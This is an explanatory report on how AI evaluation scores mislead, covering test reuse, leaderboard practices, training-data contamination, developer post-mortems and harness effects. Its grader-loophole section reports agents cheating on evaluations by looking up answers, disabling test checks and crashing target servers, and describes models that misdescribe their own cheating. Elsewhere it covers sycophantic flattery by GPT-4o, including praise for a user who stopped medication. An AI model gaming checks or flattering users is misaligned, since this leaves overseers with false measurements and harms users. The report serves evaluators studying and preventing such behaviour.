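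A set of 16 items is not much smaller than the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests for a new eval. Developers can still use such a set to tell whether an early change helped, but after they spend a few weeks keeping whichever changes score better, its score is a poor estimate of how good the agent is. Hu and Tang found that testing the original and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

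Tasks can also be selected this way. If capability tasks move to the regression suite after five passes out of five, a task that the agent passes only 90% of the time has a 59% chance of qualifying. Some newly added regression tasks will therefore fail occasionally even though nothing has broken.

A held-out set can become less reliable with reuse. If the team looks at the held-out score, changes the agent and looks again, the held-out tasks have started to influence the team's choices. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeated use can easily lead to overfitting, in which a system fits the particular test items rather than the general problem. The danger is smaller if the team uses the set sparingly. According to *The Ladder* (2015), reuse may do little harm if people check only whether their latest version scores well above the previous best.

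The bias can change decisions as well as scores. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on questions from MMLU-Pro. They found that separating prompt selection from the final test could change whether the tuned prompt appeared to beat the default. A team that skipped this separation might replace a good prompt for no benefit.

Selection also affects public rankings. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, also has 500 tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on its leaderboard. After correcting for the luck involved in coming first, they lowered the two joint leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction was larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, even before allowing for differences in harness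 between entries.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also compare several models in private and publish only the best one's score. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

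Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous names without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in contests collected between January and March 2025. They argued that a company gets an inflated score when it tests many variants and publishes only the best. In their simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission.

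The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for, under a policy published in March 2024. It also said that the size of the researchers' simulated gain, which they put at 100 points, depended entirely on how much variation they had chosen to put in. In LMArena's own simulation, the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank toward zero as new votes arrived. The margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

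LMArena is right about the overlap, since a gap of 17 points between identical models is unremarkable when the margins are around 20 points either side. But a company exploits such gaps, knowingly or not, when it publishes the higher score. LMArena's more important objection, made in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. If a company tests 27 variants and releases one that really is better, its users benefit, and a good leaderboard should help the company do that.

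New votes solve the problem of luck in the same way as a held-out set, because they weren't used to choose the model. Under the May 2025 version of LMArena's policy, if a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, the chosen model's score stays "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). New votes can't help, however, if the company used its private tests to learn what Arena voters like rather than how to make a more useful model.

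### Optimising a proxy

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An eval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the team wants. The shop using the refund agent wants to treat customers fairly and avoid wasting money, but its eval checks whether the ticket is closed, the records show a payment, and a model grader gives a good mark for empathy.

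Suppose the team spends two months keeping every edit that raises the score. Model graders tend to favour longer answers, so the apologies get longer. Closed tickets count as successes, so the agent starts closing them before customers have finished explaining. The score and the number of complaints both rise. A held-out set won't reveal this if it uses the same graders, because the agent scores better on fresh tasks too. The team would need another measure, such as how many customers write in again within a week.

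Singh and colleagues tested whether training for one measure helps on others by varying how much of a model's training data came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a large gain on one test need not carry over to others.

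Another way to look for this problem is to alter familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. But if a model had learned to fix bugs in general, small changes like these shouldn't lower its score by 13 to 16 points.

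### Test material in training data

A model can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. This is called contamination, and it often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many public tests and their solutions are available.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for contamination in four base models, which have finished their initial training on text but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", from one programming problem. In this way it recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base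 recited 9%.

The researchers then marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. It is also incomplete, since a model can learn from a test without being able to recite it word for word.

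*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* can't show how much the leaked items raised ERNIE's score, because nobody has an otherwise identical ERNIE trained without them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, which came to slightly fewer examples in total. The contaminated copy scored 10.8 points higher on average across the six benchmarks.

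Contamination can ruin a test that developers rely on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The company had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original bug fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did both for one task when given only the task's ID.

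OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. A model does much better on such a task if it has seen the original fix. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a score much above 84% would probably reflect a model's training data more than its skill.

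A team can still use a contaminated test to compare two sets of instructions for the same model. The model has memorised the same answers in both cases, so a difference in scores is still informative, although there may be little room left for improvement. The test is much less reliable for comparing two models with different training data, which is the comparison customers usually want.

Private evals are safer because their tasks aren't on the web, but they can still leak inside the company. If a developer writes eval tasks from its support records and later trains a model on those same records, the model may see the answers. An engineer might paste a failed test case into the agent's instructions as an example, which would make it useless as a test. A test set counts as held out only if someone keeps it out of the training data and the prompts.

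### Loopholes in graders

An agent can get around a test it has never seen before. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. Their paper *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. The definition applies whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

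Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web for a walkthrough. Grader gaming occurs when an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a refund agent with permission to edit the shop's database could mark a refund as processed without sending any money. A grader that checks the database would fail an agent that only claims to have issued the refund, but it would pass this agent because the record shows the refund as processed.

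CAISI searched its past test logs for cheating. In 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, agents had succeeded by looking up answers. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and disabled the checks in a test in 0.2%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to break into a server through a particular security flaw, but in 4.8% of logs they had passed by overloading the server until it crashed. CAISI treats these figures as lower bounds.

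Rates of 0.1% to 0.3% are much smaller than the refund eval's standard error of 1.3 points, but a rate of 4.8% is larger. At that rate, 24 of the 500 refund tasks would have passed through a loophole, and a score of 90% would really be about 85%. Adding tasks would shrink the standard error but not this gap. Picking the best of 20 versions could widen the gap, because a version that finds more loopholes scores higher and is more likely to be picked.

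Cheating can be much more common than CAISI's figures suggest. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Scale AI, another evaluator, found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

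Evaluators can close many of these loopholes once they know about them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI models to search the transcripts, which CAISI found the models do more reliably when given the intended solution. CAISI now runs its coding evals without internet access. It also rewrote the CVE-Bench instructions to state that crashing the server counts as a failure. For coding tasks, it suggests adding checks the agent can't see.

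The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its hacking evals and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, which slows the work down.

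Sometimes cheating leaves evaluators without a usable result. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave about 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, counting attempts that involved cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. R&D World reported that when METR left those attempts out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

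## What have internal tests missed before release?

A score can mislead even when the model hasn't cheated and nobody has chosen to report a lucky run. In 2023, some of Anthropic's models got a perfect score on a test of social bias because they weren't answering the questions.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how a bias test called BBQ misled the company's own team. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups of people. Its bias score runs from −1 (strong bias against the stereotype) to 1 (strong stereotypical bias), and 0 means no bias. When several models scored 0, the team thought it had made progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions. They weren't, and a model that never answers gets the same bias score as a fair one.

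The team had been careful. It had spent months comparing BBQ with similar tests, and one of its best engineers had spent a full week getting BBQ to work. The team lacked only a second number, the share of questions answered. An outside assessor would have noticed the problem by reading the answers, but not from the bias scores alone.

That mistake was discovered when the team shared its results with colleagues. Other faults have reached users despite much more testing, and some developers have published post-mortems explaining what went wrong.

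### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

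The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several weighted reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

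An extra signal can reverse what training rewards. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. The main signal alone favours the honest answer. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.71 and the flattering one 0.76, so training pushes the model toward flattery. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives a similar explanation. OpenAI believed that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

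OpenAI had a fairly thorough review process. It ran offline evals, which use fixed sets of test questions, on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Expert testers talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evals could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares how the users respond.

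The offline evals generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many versions of the update and sent the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

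The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If so, the testers had already identified the problem.

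OpenAI's launch process included no eval to measure sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had built such an eval in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against the testers' impressions. It chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling. Lambert considers the model's flattery an honest error in training and evaluation, though some well-respected people in the field suspected it was deliberate. OpenAI itself describes vibe checks as a way to catch problems that evals and A/B tests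 might miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to overrule the testers.

A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped either. Users in the trial probably did prefer HH, and a larger sample would only have estimated that preference more precisely. The test measured whether people liked the answers, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the answers were good for them.

Users complained almost immediately after HH became public. ChatGPT told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. According to Georgetown Law, another user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

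The previous version, GG, had much the same fault, so detection was less quick than it looks. OpenAI had released GG in late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG anyway, because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. Users probably spotted HH so fast because it was a sudden change for the worse.

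Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but asks what the tests would have shown. An ordinary regression test comparing HH with GG would have measured only the increase over a version that was already too flattering. OpenAI would also have needed to decide how much flattery was acceptable.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its launch process and to let behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give early feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentator's critique, argued that OpenAI should also test for every behaviour in the Model Spec and give its expert testers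 a veto. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not helped anyone verify them independently.

### Server faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025

A model can also get worse after release without any new training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude and send its answers to users.

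The first bug appeared on 5 August 2025. It sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic accidentally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

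The second bug began on 25 August, when a faulty configuration made Claude occasionally produce very unlikely words or characters. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the options, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they believed they had fixed the cause, so they removed it. This exposed a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one run and fail on the next.

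Anthropic checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evals and spot checks, and normally released them to a small group first. The evals missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evals.

Rough arithmetic shows that a typical eval could have revealed little about the faulty routing. The 500-task eval from the previous section had a 90% pass rate and a standard error of 1.3 points. Assuming one request per task, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server would affect about four tasks, and the score would fall by less than a point even if all four failed. If 16% of requests were misrouted and the affected tasks passed 80% of the time instead of 90%, the score would fall by 1.6 points, which is still easy to mistake for chance. An eval that bypassed the faulty routing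 would show no drop.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules made the search harder because they limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. In an early notice, quoted by Willison, the company said that a single rollout had degraded Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, thirty days after the bug appeared. In a 12 September notice in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said it had found the causes of the reported problems and addressed each one.

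Afterwards, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It built evals that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evals continuously on the systems that customers use.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users complained about the decline in Claude Code mentioned earlier. The internal evals did not detect it at first. Anthropic traced it to three changes in the product.

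| Change | Period in effect | Result of internal testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay on most tasks |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Reviews and tests found no bug |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

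The first change was a misjudgment rather than a missed bug. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks, and at the high setting it sometimes thought so long that the program appeared frozen. The evals correctly showed that medium effort reduced intelligence somewhat. But they couldn't show whether customers would accept that for more speed, and many would not. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the medium default until the company changed it back.

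The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

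This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only when someone returned to a session that had been idle for an hour, which never happens in an eval that starts every trial from scratch. Clean trials are good practice, but they hide faults that build up over a long session. Even employees who returned to idle sessions might have missed the bug, because an unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

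The third change told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. After weeks of good results, Anthropic shipped it with Opus 4.7. During the investigation, staff ran a wider range of evals while removing individual lines of the prompt, and one eval showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be the kind of chance result that may well turn up when a team runs many evals. Anthropic also lost little by removing the instruction.

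The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but didn't publish its full explanation until 23 April. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Clean internal results probably made that view easier to believe.

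Outsiders had meanwhile collected their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) judged that these symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified, although the post-mortem didn't confirm every claim. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan reports that in a more conventional test by another security company, Veracode, Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities only slightly more often than the older Opus 4.1, in 52% of tasks against 51%.

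Besides the wider evals for prompt changes described earlier, Anthropic promised to have more staff use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence. The company gave its AI code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code as well. When Anthropic reran the reviewer with that extra context on the changes that caused the second bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

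### Would an outside assessor have caught them?

These cases have five main causes, and several have more than one. The list comes largely from the companies' own accounts and leaves out any faults that nobody noticed.

| Cause | Example | Would an outside assessor have caught it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| No test for the fault | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Probably, with early access and a free choice of tests |
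| Test too coarse | Requests sent to the wrong server | Probably not |
| Changes harmless alone but not together | Removing a workaround that hid another bug | Probably not |
| Test conditions unlike real use | Reasoning lost after an idle hour | Probably not |
| Warning overruled by a metric | Expert testers' doubts about HH | Yes, but the company might have launched anyway |

Outsiders have the best chance of catching the first kind, because they bring different worries and different tests. Anyone with access to HH could have run the public sycophancy questions on it. But an outside assessor might never have received it. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update and didn't announce it in advance, and it reserves external red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. An assessor hired to test whether the model could hack or help with bioweapons would also have had little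 reason to ask it about business ideas.

Having an outsider run a coarse test doesn't make it more sensitive. To detect the fault, an outsider would need more tasks, or tasks on which the fault has a larger effect, and insiders can usually run more tests for less money. The bias score is an exception, because reading the answers would have revealed the problem.

Combinations of changes are hard for anyone to test. Ten separate changes can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more, so no team will test them all. It is more realistic to test the final product with all its changes in place. OpenAI did this with HH but missed the fault because it had no sycophancy eval. An outside assessor can also test the final product, but would have had no way of knowing that an old workaround at Anthropic was hiding a second bug.

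Some problems only arise after release. An assessor who approved Sonnet 4 before its launch could not have found a routing error that Anthropic introduced later. An outsider would have to keep testing, which can be done cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a model through its API, the connection other programs use to reach it, and tracks the probability the model assigns to that token. The method can detect a change as small as one additional training step, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. According to the paper, changes to models behind APIs otherwise go largely unmonitored.

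Such a monitor can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. It could also have missed Anthropic's routing error. With 0.8% of requests affected, 100 independent requests have only a 55% chance of including an affected one, and a monitor whose requests kept going to the same healthy server would have encountered none. The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and related products and did not affect the API, so an outsider testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

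Testing the product itself would be better. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes an independent tracker that began running Claude Code on programming tasks every day after the September 2025 post-mortem. The number of tasks is again a problem. With 50 tasks a day and a pass rate near 50%, each daily score has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A month of results would reveal much smaller changes, but by then users would probably have complained. Standard programming tasks also don't include an hour's break in the middle. Laurenzo's audit had an advantage here because it used records of real work, but it could only show the decline after it had happened.

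OpenAI's own testers had already noticed the problem, but OpenAI overruled their warning. An outside tester with the same doubts would have had to argue against the same A/B result. That tester would have made a difference only if OpenAI had given their doubts more weight than those of its own experts, or if they could have delayed the launch.

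## Do developers' published scores hold up when others run the tests?

Many readers suspect that companies inflate the scores they publish. Outsiders can check by running the same test on the same model. If they get about the same number, the score is reproducible. A customer choosing between two models also needs their scores to be comparable, meaning that both models were given the same test under the same conditions. The test also has to measure something the customer cares about. A score can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

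### Repeating the test

GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared developers' own scores on it with scores from Epoch's own runs. The comparison covered eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each the best-performing one Epoch had tested from its developer. Epoch took the developers' scores from their papers, blog posts or documentation. Mistral had published no score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

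| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Developers' published scores held up when others ran the tests. None of the differences between the two sets of scores was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. This is evidence against the view that developers inflate their scores.

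Epoch's test could still have missed a small exaggeration. Its standard errors ran from 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Of the seven developers other than Mistral, six published a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. If the gaps were due to chance, at least six of the seven would favour the developer about one time in sixteen. That is weak evidence of a slight bias, perhaps because some companies publish the better of two runs. Even if the bias is real, a difference of one point should rarely change which model a customer buys.

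The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per company. GPQA Diamond is also among the easier tests to repeat, because the model only has to read a question and pick an answer. Scores may well agree less on tests of agents, where the setup matters more. If the answers were in a model's training data, everyone who runs the test will get the same inflated score.

### How two honest scores can differ

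Testers have to make many choices even when they run a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that decisions at every stage, including how to word the prompt, can change the result, which makes any two scores hard to compare.

One decision is how to turn several attempts into a score. Averaging them makes the score less noisy but no higher on average. The developer can instead use voting, which means asking the model the same question many times and submitting its most common answer. Suppose a model picks the right one of four answers 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. Its most common answer in 64 attempts will be right about 95% of the time. Voting can also lower the score on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

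On AIME, a maths competition, OpenAI scored its o1 model by a vote among 64 answers and the later o3 by a vote among 8. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and let the model use tools, such as running code. It warned in a footnote that readers shouldn't directly compare scores with and without tools. Each method is legitimate, but a chart that puts the scores side by side mixes improvements in the model with changes in how the test was run. Epoch found no evidence that voting had inflated the GPQA scores it checked.

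A company may also change its own test setup between models. Anthropic altered its method for the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified in nearly every release from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7. It tested 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it tools for running commands, editing files and planning. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results of 25 attempts per task. For Opus 4.7, it averaged five attempts at maximum reasoning effort.

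The number of attempts averaged doesn't distort the comparison here, but the reasoning setting probably does. When the score rises from one Claude model to the next, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from longer reasoning.

OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini until it stopped reporting the benchmark, it averaged four attempts on the same 477 tasks, at least where it gave details, so its scores never covered quite the same tasks as Anthropic's. A model that passes 80% of those 477 tasks could score anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on all 500, depending on how it does on the 23 that OpenAI left out, and the top models on a leaderboard are often closer together than that.

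Companies have ordinary reasons for these changes. If some of the planned runs fail in the hectic weeks before a launch, a company may report an average of fewer runs rather than start again. Companies also train their models to work with particular tools, so they can fairly argue that a shared setup would understate the performance customers will get.

The computers that run an agent's test can also affect its score. According to Rentier Digital's *The AI Model You Chose Was Picked by a Server*, Anthropic ran one model with six server setups and found that its scores varied by 6 points. That is more than twice the largest gap in Epoch's comparison.

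### One model, two harnesses

The harness can affect a score far more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, which built the test. On ARC Prize's standard harness, the same model scored 70.3%, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize verified the results, so misreporting doesn't explain the gap.

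The difference is what the model can carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and preserves only the notes that the model saves. Its other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that a company built for its own models. OpenAI's features retain the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

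ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for that model's predecessor, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort in September.

| Reasoning effort (GPT-6 Astra) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

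The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Because a harness's effect depends on the other settings, readers can't correct for a different harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

ARC Prize adopted this double reporting after a dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In August, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI had rerun the test with its own settings and claimed a higher score than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it avoided company-specific settings to keep the comparison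 fair.

Both had a point, and the better score to use depends on the decision. The adapter score is more useful to a business that plans to run Astra through OpenAI's own software, and the standard score is more useful to someone who wants to know which model copes best under identical conditions. The choice can reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, which is almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra's score. But in ARC Prize's results table, which appears to list each model's best setup, Astra leads Fable by 100% to 97.7%.

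Comparing scores from different harnesses misleads readers. The results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at almost 100% in September, which looks like a gain of 92 points in two months, but the gain on the standard harness was 55 points. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher figure. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role, because the standard score of 62.7% was itself a record and eight times the previous model's.

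### Choosing which scores to publish

A company also decides which tests to mention. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model scores higher on ten of 20 benchmarks. Each company can then publish a table of only the ten where its own model leads, and every number in both tables will be accurate and reproducible.

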